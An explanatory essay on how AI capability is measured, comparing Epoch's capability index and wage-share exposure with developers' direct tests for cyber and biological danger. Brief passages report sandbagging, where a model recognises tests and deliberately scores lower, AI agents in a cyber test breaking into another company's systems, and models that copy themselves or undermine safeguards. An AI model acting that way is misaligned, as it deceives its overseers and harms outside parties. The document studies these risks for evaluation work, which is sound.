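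The choice of benchmarks also implicitly determines how much each skill counts towards the score. Full item response theory uses the answers to individual questions, which are unavailable for many benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's overall score. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore make it count twice, even though the questions and answers were the same. Ho and colleagues think their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Highly specialized models can also score low despite being very capable in their own field.

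Saturated benchmarks, on which models get nearly everything right, cause a different problem because the formula converts a score of exactly 100 percent into infinite capability. Epoch therefore changes such scores to 99.9 percent before fitting the statistical model. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9 percent implies a capability about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99 percent implies 22 points. Scores on other benchmarks moderate the final estimate, but it still depends on the replacement value, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Fourati's coherence measure has the same weakness with scores of zero.

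New, harder benchmarks reduce saturation, but their difficulty is poorly known at first. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates it, because few models have scored well on the newest tests yet. Scores for the most advanced models therefore depend on the benchmarks whose difficulty is least well known.

Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which raises the index without an equal gain in general ability. Epoch says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates the gap between open-weight models and the best closed models. Epoch runs many benchmarks itself and uses independent leaderboards, which reduces the bias from developers reporting only their best results but does not remove the effect of training for the benchmarks.

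Finally, a single scale works only if the order of difficulty is mostly the same for all test takers, and it often differs between people and AI models. Leading models at first failed the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles that people could solve, though they could answer graduate-level science questions that most people could not. Because no single difficulty rating for each test fits both groups, the index can rank AI models against each other but cannot show how close they are to matching a person.

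## Testing for each dangerous capability directly

Epoch's general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a model could in principle become much better at hacking while its score barely changed. Supporters of direct testing conclude that no general score should be used as a proxy for a danger. They start from a particular harm, work out how someone could use AI to cause it, and test whether a model has the required abilities. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks that work this way.

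### The case for separate tests

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of AI developers, and its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how members run such tests. They begin with a threat model, which describes how a severe harm could happen and identifies the steps that stop most people today. They usually write it with specialists in the field. If the main obstacle to making a biological weapon is laboratory skill, the developer needs to know whether a model can guide a beginner through laboratory work. If it can, the developer knows what kind of help to block, which it could not learn from a wage share of 40 percent or an index score of 170.

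OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five conditions. There must be a plausible path from AI to the harm, and a test that closely tracks the risk. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must not have been possible with the tools available in about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Most of what the general measures count fails these conditions. For example, a model that gets better at drafting contracts raises the wage share but doesn't bring anyone closer to a mass attack.

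A single score also hides differences in how dangerous one model is across fields. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's verdicts on two models from November 2026. Both had reached OpenAI's higher danger level for cybersecurity and its lower one for biology, but only Astra had reached the lower level for AI self-improvement.

General benchmarks are still useful in direct testing because full tests are slow and expensive. Developers first compare a new model with one they have already judged safe. If the new model is weaker on every benchmark, they can usually skip the full tests. The Frontier Model Forum recommends choosing benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader abilities, such as mathematical reasoning, so this comparison depends on something like a general factor. The comparison cannot show that a model is safe if it is stronger than all its predecessors.

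For those models, developers can test whether AI removes a specific bottleneck, such as a beginner's lack of laboratory skill. This works only if the experts have identified the right bottleneck. A threat simulation avoids that assumption by having people attempt a long sequence of the steps that lead to harm, with harmless substitutes for the dangerous parts.

### From a threat to a safeguard

OpenAI's handling of Astra's hacking ability in 2026 followed the whole chain. The threat was that attackers, or the model itself, could break into military or industrial systems. The capability was finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI has two thresholds for each danger, "High" for models that make existing kinds of harm more likely and "Critical" for models that make new kinds possible.

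On August 7, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the immediate steps, which included restricting the model's network access and pausing any work with it that did not meet the new security rules. OpenAI took these steps before its tests had shown that the model was at the Critical level.

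On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra had broken into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in tests led by experts. OpenAI limited access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities, trained it to refuse more harmful requests, and added monitors that could stop its actions.

The last step, deciding how to respond, was the weakest. The threshold provided a warning, but OpenAI had to work out much of its response afterwards. The 2025 framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level, but did not define the standard for them. OpenAI paused some training, partly because of a separate security incident, and continued smaller runs under stricter controls. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concedes that the company needed an approach that went beyond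 the framework.

Other companies connect thresholds to safeguards differently. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches one of its "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some fields. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that any developer whose model crosses a threshold make a strong argument that catastrophic harm is unlikely. Anthropic does not specify the tests in detail because it doubts that anyone can yet say in advance which tests will be conclusive. It also does not promise to follow all its recommendations if competitors ignore them.

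### What an uplift trial compares

In an uplift trial, researchers give two groups of people the same task. One group can use the AI model and the other cannot. The result is the difference between the groups:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

An uplift study measures what the model adds to a person's abilities, which a benchmark cannot do. A model could get full marks on a biology exam and still not help beginners, because they fail at the practical work or could have found the same answers online. Uplift could also be large from a model with a mediocre score, if it supplied the one step that people were missing.

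Small trials give very uncertain estimates of uplift. If 8 of 20 people succeed with AI and 5 of 20 succeed without it, the uplift is 15 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −14 to 44 points. The model might be no help, or it might more than double the success rate. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 6 to 24 points. A developer who wants to show that a model is safe needs a large trial, because finding no significant uplift in a small one is only weak evidence of safety.

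The result also depends on what the second group may use. The baseline for OpenAI's biology threshold is the tools available in 2021, while the suggested baseline for Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon is the best AI models of 2023. If the second group can use last year's AI models, the trial measures only what the newest model adds. Each model in a series could then show a small uplift while the total grew large. But an old baseline is hard to recreate, since ordinary search engines now give AI answers.

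### How the companies word their thresholds

The table compares the thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework with those in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026.

| Danger | Company and level | What a model must be able to do or cause | Worded as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | OpenAI, High | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Ability |
| Biology | Anthropic, known weapons | Give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using a weapon that could cause catastrophe | Ability |
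| Biology | OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a threat from start to finish without people | Ability |
| Biology | Anthropic, new weapons | Take the place of the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Work replaced |
| Cyber | OpenAI, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the search for useful flaws and ways to exploit them | Ability |
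| Cyber | OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Ability |
| AI research | OpenAI, High | Help as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting each of OpenAI's researchers | Work replaced |
| AI research | OpenAI, Critical | Outperform human research scientists, or cut the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024 | Ability, or progress sped up |
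| AI research | Anthropic | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, or double the pace of AI progress | Work replaced, or progress sped up |

Anthropic's list has no threshold for cyberattack, even though the company had withheld Mythos Preview three months earlier because of its hacking ability. The list does have a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets. That threshold depends partly on how people use a system, so measuring ability alone could not show whether a system had crossed it.

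Most of the biology and cyber thresholds describe abilities. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is closer to the economic measure, because it depends on whether a model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop them. A wage share measures substitution across all jobs, so it would give these experts almost no weight. Anthropic puts their number in the hundreds. If 300 of them earned $500,000 each, their pay would be 0.0015 percent of a $10 trillion wage bill.

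The economic question is even clearer in AI research, where a model meets Anthropic's threshold if it can replace the entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. This is in effect a wage share of 100 percent for a few occupations at one company, with a price limit.

The alternative condition, a doubled pace of progress, is close to the second general measure. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that "progress" means the growth of AI's aggregate capabilities, not researchers' productivity, since doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double progress. To meet the condition, progress must be more than twice as fast as the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over an extended period without much help from AI, and AI research must be a plausible cause.

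A capability index is the obvious way to check for this, so the threshold has the same weaknesses as those indexes. One of Anthropic's two estimates of the speedup at Mythos Preview is just under a doubling, and the other is far above it. Neither would have met the condition about the cause, because Anthropic attributed the speedup to human researchers.

OpenAI's version requires several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed, for example a new generation about every four weeks. If "several" means three, a model could go through about three generations of improvement before OpenAI could confirm that the threshold had been met. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. Its leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework has no criterion for deciding when a model has become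 one.

### Saturated tests and contested judgements

A low score on an easy test is good evidence of safety, because a model that fails a simplified task will probably fail the real one. A perfect score is much weaker evidence of danger. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that material from the test had leaked into the training data, so it built a replacement from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Developers must keep replacing dangerous-capability tests, just as they replace ordinary benchmarks, but the work requires more specialized experts.

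When tests can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, developers rely on judgement. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, Anthropic partly used a survey of its employees to conclude that the model had not reached its threshold for AI research. The model counted as below the threshold if most respondents thought that it could not automate a junior researcher's job and that it made them less than three times as productive. Critics objected that a model would pass even if 40 percent of the staff thought it could do the job. If that many informed people thought so, it would be strong evidence of danger.

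Anthropic (2026) accepted much of this in its February report on Opus 4.6. It still judged the model to be below the threshold, but wrote that this had become harder to establish and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published an analysis of how the model might sabotage the company's work. Its policy required a similar analysis only for models that had crossed the threshold, so this precaution did not depend on getting the verdict exactly right.

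Companies also have a commercial interest in these judgements. *OpenAI's red line* points out that outside organizations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber dangers, but none tested it for AI self-improvement. It argues that independent bodies should make the final decisions. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and another senior official have the final say on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release. The policy requires outside review if a model crosses the AI research threshold and the public report leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it.

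Better judges would not help if a model recognized a test and deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor, and its scores on one set of biology tests fell slightly. Mowshowitz worries about sandbagging there, though a small drop could have other causes. Models could also sandbag on general benchmarks, but they have a more obvious reason to do so when success would bring restrictions.

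Tests of dangerous abilities can also do damage. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cyber tests broke into another company's systems. Astra was not involved. OpenAI later isolated its test environments more strictly.

### Dangers nobody has listed

Direct tests miss any danger that nobody has thought of. Under OpenAI's five conditions, a known danger also cannot get a threshold if there is no workable test for it. In 2025, OpenAI was still developing tests for several other dangers, including models that copy themselves or undermine their own safeguards. It also moved persuasion out of the framework and now handles it through rules on how its models behave and how people may use them.

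The ease of testing affects which dangers get attention. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers any field where fast progress could disrupt international security, such as energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. Its stronger reason is that faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers sooner, so watching it gives some protection against threats that nobody is testing for.

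OpenAI has gone further and begun testing a broad ability, creative research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes EUREKA-Bench, in which a model invents new methods in computational biology and is scored on their accuracy and novelty. The tasks are ordinary science, such as predicting how stable a protein is. OpenAI includes them because this ability could lead to dangerous lines of work that are "hard to anticipate".

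## Why the two measures disagree about the same system

A general measure of AI capability is still useful because direct tests can miss dangers. But the wage share and cognitive breadth can rank the same AI systems in opposite orders. An invented example shows how this happens, and changing one part of it at a time separates the causes.

### A reliable clerk and an unreliable polymath

Suppose a small economy has five occupations, a wage bill of $100 million, and two AI systems for sale, Ledger and Polymath. Ledger does routine office work and gets 99 percent of the steps right. Polymath can attempt almost any task that doesn't require a body, but gets only 80 percent of the steps right.

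On a battery like the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, with ten abilities worth 10 points each, Polymath scores twice as high as Ledger.

| Abilities | Ledger | Polymath |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing, mathematics, working memory, speed | 10 each | 8 each |
| Knowledge, reasoning, memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing | 0 each | 8 each |
| Total | 40 | 80 |

To calculate the wage share, suppose employers hand over a task only if the system succeeds at least 95 percent of the time. Each task has five steps, and one mistake ruins the result. Ledger's success rate is 0.99^5, or 95 percent, and Polymath's is 0.8^5, or 33 percent.

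Polymath therefore can't be used for paid work, except for the fifth of the developers' work where a computer can test each program automatically. There, Polymath can keep trying until a program passes. If its attempts are independent, it has a 98 percent chance of getting at least one of ten right.

| Occupation | Workers and average pay | Wage bill | Ledger can do | Polymath can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
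| Clerks | 600 at $50,000 | $30m | 80%, or $24m | 0 |
| Software developers | 150 at $120,000 | $18m | 10%, or $1.8m | 20%, or $3.6m |
| Teachers | 300 at $60,000 | $18m | 10%, or $1.8m | 0 |
| Surgeons | 40 at $300,000 | $12m | 10%, or $1.2m | 0 |
| Builders | 440 at $50,000 | $22m | 10%, or $2.2m | 0 |
| Total | | $100m | $31m | $3.6m |

Ledger's wage share is 31 percent and Polymath's is 3.6 percent, so the ranking reverses.

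### Reliability and cost

Most of the reversal comes from reliability. If a rater asked only whether a system had the abilities each task needs, Polymath might get credit for 90 percent of the clerks' work, all of the developers', half of the teachers', a quarter of the surgeons' and a tenth of the builders'. That comes to $59.2 million, and Polymath would lead on both measures. Many exposure ratings are closer to this kind of rating than to an employer's standard, so a wage share based on them will probably agree with a battery more often than one based on finished work.

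The two measures also respond differently when a system improves. If Polymath's accuracy per step rose from 80 to 95 percent, its battery score would rise from 80 to 95. But it would still complete only 77 percent of five-step tasks, and its wage share would stay at 3.6 percent. At 99 percent accuracy, its battery score would rise to 99 and its wage share would jump to 59 percent. The wage share would change more smoothly in a real economy, because tasks vary in length and employers vary in how much failure they accept. Breadth could still rise long before the wage share did.

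Cost affects the wage share but not cognitive breadth. Clerks and builders earn $25 an hour and teachers earn $30, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours. If Ledger cost $28 for each hour of human work it replaced, nobody would use it in place of a clerk or a builder. A wage share that counted only profitable automation would then fall from 31 to 4.8 percent, even though Ledger's abilities had not changed.

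### Weights and missing abilities

If half of the clerks' wage bill went to builders instead, Ledger's wage share would drop from 31 to 20.5 percent, but its battery score would still be 40.

The battery's equal weights don't reflect how much jobs demand each ability. Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, estimated how much 119 occupations rely on each of 14 cognitive abilities. Quantitative reasoning, comprehension and communication were among the most important in most jobs. Vision, hearing and navigation mattered in only a small minority of jobs, yet vision and hearing make up a fifth of the battery.

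This finding probably understates the importance of the senses. Tolan and colleagues explain that their raters often marked "sensorimotor interaction" for a task instead of vision or hearing. Job descriptions may also leave out basic abilities that employers expect of everyone but that a machine may lack, such as moving around, following simple orders and understanding other people.

The battery adds up scores for separate abilities, but a job usually needs several abilities at once. If Ledger could no longer read or write, its battery score would fall from 40 to 30, and its wage share would fall from 31 percent to zero because all its work involves documents. If it lost its speed instead, its battery score would also fall to 30, but its wage share might not change, because a slow system can process invoices overnight.

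AI may be able to do much of the thinking in a job without being able to replace the worker. *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* finds that advances in AI and robotics have made several high-level cognitive skills automatable. Highly skilled occupations are still at lower risk of automation, because they also need abilities that machines lack.

A tool can sometimes replace a missing ability. Ledger scores zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-5 did, but it can look up what a customer ordered last month in the company's database. Without the database, it might do only 40 percent of the clerks' work, and its wage share would fall to 19 percent. If the examiner tested it without the database, its battery score would be 40 whether or not it had the database at work. Tolan and colleagues count outside aids such as databases and diaries as part of memory, which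 would bring the two measures closer together.

### Physical work

A perfect score on the battery would not bring Polymath's wage share to 100 percent, because the remaining $40.8 million pays for work that needs a body, which the battery does not test. Conversely, a robot that did half of the builders' work and nothing else would have a wage share of 11 percent but might score close to zero on the battery.

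The division between mental and physical work differs from the division between office and manual jobs. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, count surgery, arguing a case in court and classroom teaching as physical because someone has to be there. Manual occupations alone account for 44 percent of US employment and 30 percent of earnings.

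Some abilities count for almost nothing on either measure. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed testing whether a machine could enter an average American home and make coffee. The cognitive battery doesn't test the physical skills this takes, and people don't earn wages for making coffee at home.

### Why the wage yardstick moves

Wages also change in response to AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, note that when a technology takes over a task, that task tends to lose value in the labor market, while tasks that complement it tend to gain value. A wage share based on current pay can therefore fall because AI has taken over tasks.

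Suppose a company pays people $50 million a year for data entry and $50 million for visiting customers. Once AI can do all the data entry, the wage share is 50 percent. Competition from AI then cuts pay for data entry to $5 million, while pay for visits rises to $60 million. At current wages, the share is $5 million out of $65 million, or about 8 percent. At base-year wages, those paid before AI arrived, it is still 50 percent. Next, AI becomes able to do 40 percent of the work involved in visits, such as planning them and writing the reports.

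| Stage | Share at base-year wages | Share at current wages |
|---|---|---|
| AI learns data entry | 50% | 50% |
| Pay for data entry falls and pay for visits rises | 50% | 8% |
| AI learns 40% of the visiting work | 70% | 45% |

The base-year column never falls while AI is improving, so it is the better record of capability. The current-wage column shows how much of today's pay is still exposed, which is useful for planning but could mislead someone watching for danger. But base-year weights become outdated as new jobs appear, and ratings age as well. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, point out that scores calculated in 2023 are still a central input to the debate about the future of work.

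Automation doesn't always lower total pay for a task. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports an example from Jeffrey Roach, chief economist of LPL Financial. Diagnostic imaging centers, which many people had expected to cut staff, were hiring in spring 2026 because lower costs had brought in more patients. Demand for bookkeeping, however, had fallen.

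Kording and Marinescu's Brookings Institution paper models the same effect for a whole economy. It divides production into a physical sector and an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely. AI takes over the intelligence sector first because the price of AI falls much faster than the price of robots. By the paper's figures, the cost of a given AI task halves about every six months, while the average price of an industrial robot took 30 years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000.

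The two sectors need each other, as a meal needs both a cook and a recipe. With the paper's baseline values, the formula for output is:

output = [0.2 × physical^(−0.67) + 0.8 × intelligence^(−0.67)]^(−1/0.67)

The negative exponent makes the sectors complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other. The intelligence sector's share of all revenue is:

intelligence share = 0.8 × intelligence^(−0.67) ÷ [0.2 × physical^(−0.67) + 0.8 × intelligence^(−0.67)]

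If both sectors start at 1, the intelligence share is 80 percent. If intelligence grows tenfold and physical production stays the same, the share falls to 46 percent and total output rises to about 4.4 times its starting level. After a hundredfold increase in intelligence, the share is 15 percent and output is about 8.6 times its starting level. However much intelligence grows, output can never exceed about 11 times its starting level, a limit Kording and Marinescu call intelligence saturation.

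The effect on wages is even more extreme, because the intelligence sector's revenue increasingly goes to the owners of AI. Once AI does all the intelligence tasks, every worker in the model has a physical job. Nobody earns a wage for tasks AI can do, so the wage share of those tasks is zero at current pay. At base-year pay, it might be about 70 percent, since manual jobs earn roughly 30 percent of wages today.

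Average pay can move in either direction along the way. In the baseline version of the model, the wage is proportional to:

(output ÷ share of workers in physical jobs)^1.67

Suppose automation pushes the share of workers in physical jobs from 30 to 33 percent. Wages fall by about 7 percent if output rises by 5 percent, but rise by about 8 percent if output rises by 15 percent. In the baseline simulation, wages rise and then fall as automation proceeds. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off.

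These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Nobody has directly measured how well intelligence can replace physical production, so Kording and Marinescu borrowed the −0.67 from studies of machines and labor in US manufacturing. They chose the 0.2 weight to produce a rise and fall in wages. If the two sectors could easily replace each other, the intelligence share would grow instead of shrinking. Even then, the measurement problem would remain, because workers would leave the tasks that AI took over.

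### From abilities to occupations

Researchers have tried to translate one measure into the other by working out which abilities each job needs. Tolan and colleagues took 59 work tasks from worker surveys and the O*NET database. Six raters marked which of the 14 abilities were absolutely necessary for each task, and an ability counted if at least two of them marked it. Writing letters, for example, needs comprehension and communication. Other researchers linked the same abilities to 328 AI benchmarks. An occupation's exposure is then:

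exposure = sum over abilities of (ability's share of the job's needs × AI research activity on that ability)

The shares for each job add up to 1, so a job that needs many abilities depends less on any one of them. Tolan and colleagues compare a surgeon with someone who checks online content for offensive images. Suppose research activity is 0.8 for vision and 0.1 for handling objects. If the checker needs only vision and the surgeon needs both abilities equally, the checker's exposure is 0.8 and the surgeon's is 0.45. This is more sensible than giving both jobs 0.8, but it still lets a high score for vision offset a low score for handling objects. If surgery is impossible without both abilities, the surgeon's exposure should depend on the lower score.

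"Research activity" here means how often documents in an archive of writing about AI mentioned each benchmark, up to 2018. Tolan and colleagues used it because scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, and they acknowledge that effort is not the same as progress. Exposure rose with wages, as in other studies, and came mostly from abilities used to handle ideas, such as comprehension. Doctors, teachers and office clerks were more exposed than cleaners and waiters. The exposure scores correlated at less than 0.5 with each of three other exposure measures.

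The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, compares levels of ability instead. Its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* gives two reasons for starting from abilities. There are far fewer abilities than work tasks, and a single task often needs several abilities that AI has to different degrees. The OECD therefore uses nine ability scales with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, and level 5 matches every aspect of the human ability. Two of the scales, manipulation and robotic intelligence, concern physical work, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*.

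The next step is to decide what level each job requires. For example, the OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* tentatively puts a teacher's task of adapting lessons to students' needs at level 5 for language and social interaction and level 4 for problem solving. The first ratings, from November 2024, placed AI at about level 2 or 3 on the nine scales.

In May 2026, the OECD used this method to publish a "capability gap" for about 900 occupations. A gap of zero means that AI already has every ability at the level the job requires.

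| Occupation group | Capability gap |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Law | 5.8 |
| Teaching | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Both studies find office clerks highly exposed, but they disagree about teachers and doctors. Tolan and colleagues rank both near the top for exposure, while the OECD gives teaching one of the largest gaps between what AI can do and what the job requires, and lists psychiatrists and anesthesiologists among the best-protected occupations. The methods explain at least part of this. Tolan and colleagues score a job as more exposed for each ability it needs that AI researchers are working on, while the OECD measures what AI still lacks. Tolan and colleagues also expect AI to help doctors more often than replace them.

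The OECD also finds a surprisingly small gap for food preparation, less than half that for law, although Anthropic found no significant use of its models in cooks' work. A kitchen job may need only a little more skill at handling objects than machines have, but a machine without that skill can't do the job at all. The size of a gap is therefore a poor guide to how much of the work AI can do now.

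Cognitive breadth may be a better guide to what comes next. Wealth Professional reports that if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, high exposure would spread from clerical work to computing, finance and parts of management and the life sciences. These fields tend to pay well, so a small increase in breadth could raise the wage share a lot.

A third attempt, *Benchmarking the Future of Work* (Gulati, 2025), links AI benchmarks to 52 human abilities from O*NET, and those abilities to occupations. New benchmark results can then update every occupation's exposure without a new survey of jobs. This makes the method useful for tracking trends, but it depends on the benchmarks covering what each job needs.

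Translating from abilities would not necessarily solve the problem of Ledger and Polymath. A method that counted 8 out of 10 as good enough would again rank Polymath first. The OECD partly avoids this by requiring "robust and reliable performance" before it assigns a level. But its ratings describe the best AI of any kind on each scale, not one particular system. A job could have a gap of zero because one system reads well and another handles objects well, even if no system can do both.

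### Weights as value judgements

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that no definition of human-level AI can be neutral. It calls intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes behavior and judges it to be good. Defining AGI by economically valuable work treats other work as less valuable, and leaving out physical tasks ranks mental abilities above physical ones. By the same argument, the battery's equal weights are also a value judgment.

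They are right that someone has to choose, but not all the results depend on that choice. Ledger would beat Polymath on the battery only if its four abilities carried more than 80 percent of the weight. Even in an economy with no clerks, Polymath would have the higher wage share only if developers earned more than half of all pay. Each measure's ranking stays the same within those wide limits because the reversal between the two measures comes mainly from the standard of success.

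The reliability standard depends on what the measure is for. An employer running a payroll needs 95 percent reliability or better, while someone who can discard failed attempts without consequence needs much less. Once people agree on a purpose, such as forecasting a particular harm, they can settle much of the choice of weights and standards by testing which ones forecast that harm best. They may still disagree about which harms matter most, which measurement cannot settle.

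## Which measure better predicts cyber and biological capabilities

A general measure can warn of a danger by including the dangerous skill itself or by tracking other abilities that tend to improve with it. The wage share and cognitive breadth both give very little weight to the skills relevant to cyberattacks and biological weapons, so any warning has to come from the other abilities they track.

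### What the relevant occupations earn

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the average US wage was $69,770 in May 2025. The 6.4 million people in construction and extraction jobs made up 4.1 percent of employment. These figures imply about 156 million jobs in total and a wage bill of about $10.9 trillion.

Information security analysts, who protect computer systems from attack, number 190,650 and earn an average of $132,510, according to the page *Information Security Analysts*, which reproduces the bureau's data. For microbiologists and biochemists, a smaller group, the table uses generous estimates of 100,000 workers earning $120,000 each.

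| Occupation | Workers | Average pay | Total pay | Share of wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information security analysts | 190,650 | $132,510 | $25.3 billion | 0.23% |
| Microbiologists and biochemists (assumed figures) | 100,000 | $120,000 | $12.0 billion | 0.11% |
| Both groups | 290,650 | | $37.3 billion | 0.34% |
| Construction and extraction | 6.4 million | $65,360 | $418 billion | 3.84% |

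If AI went from doing none of the work of these analysts and scientists to doing all of it, the wage share would rise by about a third of a percentage point. It would rise slightly more if robots took on a tenth of construction and extraction work. Either change would be too small to detect given the disagreement between AI raters that Yin, Vu and Persico found.

Growth in the security profession won't raise its share of the wage bill much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 21 percent more information security analysts by 2035. Even if total employment stayed the same and analysts' pay rose in step with everyone else's, their share would reach only 0.28 percent.

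The score for security analysts alone would be more informative than the total, but it would no longer be a general measure. It would also describe the work of defenders, which only partly overlaps with the work of attackers. For example, security analysts spend time on company policy and staff training, which are no help in an attack.

### What the battery counts

Cognitive breadth has a similar limit. Hendrycks and colleagues define six strategically important types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI.

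| Type | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Create new pathogens that could cause a pandemic |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex campaigns against critical infrastructure |
| Self-sustaining AI | Operate on its own indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence |
| Recursive AI | Do all AI research and development without people, producing much more advanced AI |
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed people in virtually all areas |
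| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones |

The battery's weights show how biological and cyber capabilities could arrive early. Biology falls under science, which is part of general knowledge and worth 2 points out of 100. GPT-4 already had both points in 2023, so a model that knew far more biology would score no higher for it. Programming is not on the list of abilities, so a model could become an expert hacker without gaining any points for that skill.

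The battery tests some abilities that hacking and biology draw on, such as reasoning and planning. But GPT-5 had only 3 points left to gain in reasoning, so a future rise in its total score might come mainly from getting better at hearing music or moving a mouse quickly.

A capability index has no maximum, so it can keep measuring improvement in skills after the battery's scores for them have reached their maximum. This makes the index the more promising version of cognitive breadth for predicting dangerous capabilities. Most of the available evidence is also about indexes.

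### Evidence that dangerous skills follow general ones

Early support came from studies of model size. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, and work by Ilić and Gignac, for the finding that many AI abilities correlate highly with pretraining compute, the amount of calculation in the first stage of a model's training. If hazardous knowledge follows the same pattern, a model with more pretraining compute should have more of it. The finding is now less useful for forecasting because reasoning models have gained so much from later stages of training.

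Recent scores on Epoch AI's cyber index also rise with those on its general index. The first two general scores below come from Epoch AI's spring 2026 data. The other general scores and all the cyber scores come from Mantell and Stewart.

| Model | General index | Cyber index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 156 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158 | 162 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | 171 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 171 |

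The correlation between the two columns is 0.98, but this is weak evidence of a close relationship because there are only four models, and two of them are much newer than the others. GPT-5.5 came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4 and scored 2 points higher on the general index but 5 points higher on the cyber index. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some cyber scores come from only a few tests.

Evidence on biology is thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. The evaluation found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks. Open-weight models were about four months behind on general scores around that time, so the general gap would have roughly predicted the gap on these tasks. But "a few months" is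 too vague to show whether biology follows general ability closely.

Biology tests also differ in what they measure. Hendrycks and colleagues refer to two sets of questions in their definition of pandemic AI, one on hazardous knowledge and one on virology. A general score may predict how well a model answers such questions, since both depend on what the model learned from text. But it may not predict well how much the model would help a person in a laboratory, which requires an uplift trial to measure.

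Developers can also deliberately weaken the link between general capability and hazardous knowledge. The hazardous-knowledge test, WMDP, came with research on "unlearning", the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. If unlearning works, a model's general score could stay high while its hazardous knowledge falls. A forecast based on earlier models would then overestimate the danger.

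The economic measure has some indirect support in cybersecurity. Most exposure ratings describe AI as a whole, so researchers cannot use them to compare models, but tests of paid work give each model a score. On one such test, the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can complete a cyber operation from start to finish. Claude Mythos 5, a model of the same class as Fable 5, scored 36.7 percent on it, more than twice Opus 4.8's 16.6 percent.

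The gains may be similar because both tests require completing a long piece of work without a serious mistake. As with Polymath, success can stay near zero while general ability rises steadily. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored zero on CyScenarioBench, although their general scores of 155 and 153 were close to GPT-5.5's 158. A test of finished work might therefore be a better measure of the reliability an attacker needs than an average of many short tests, but one pair of models from one company is too little evidence to establish this.

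### The jump at Mythos Preview

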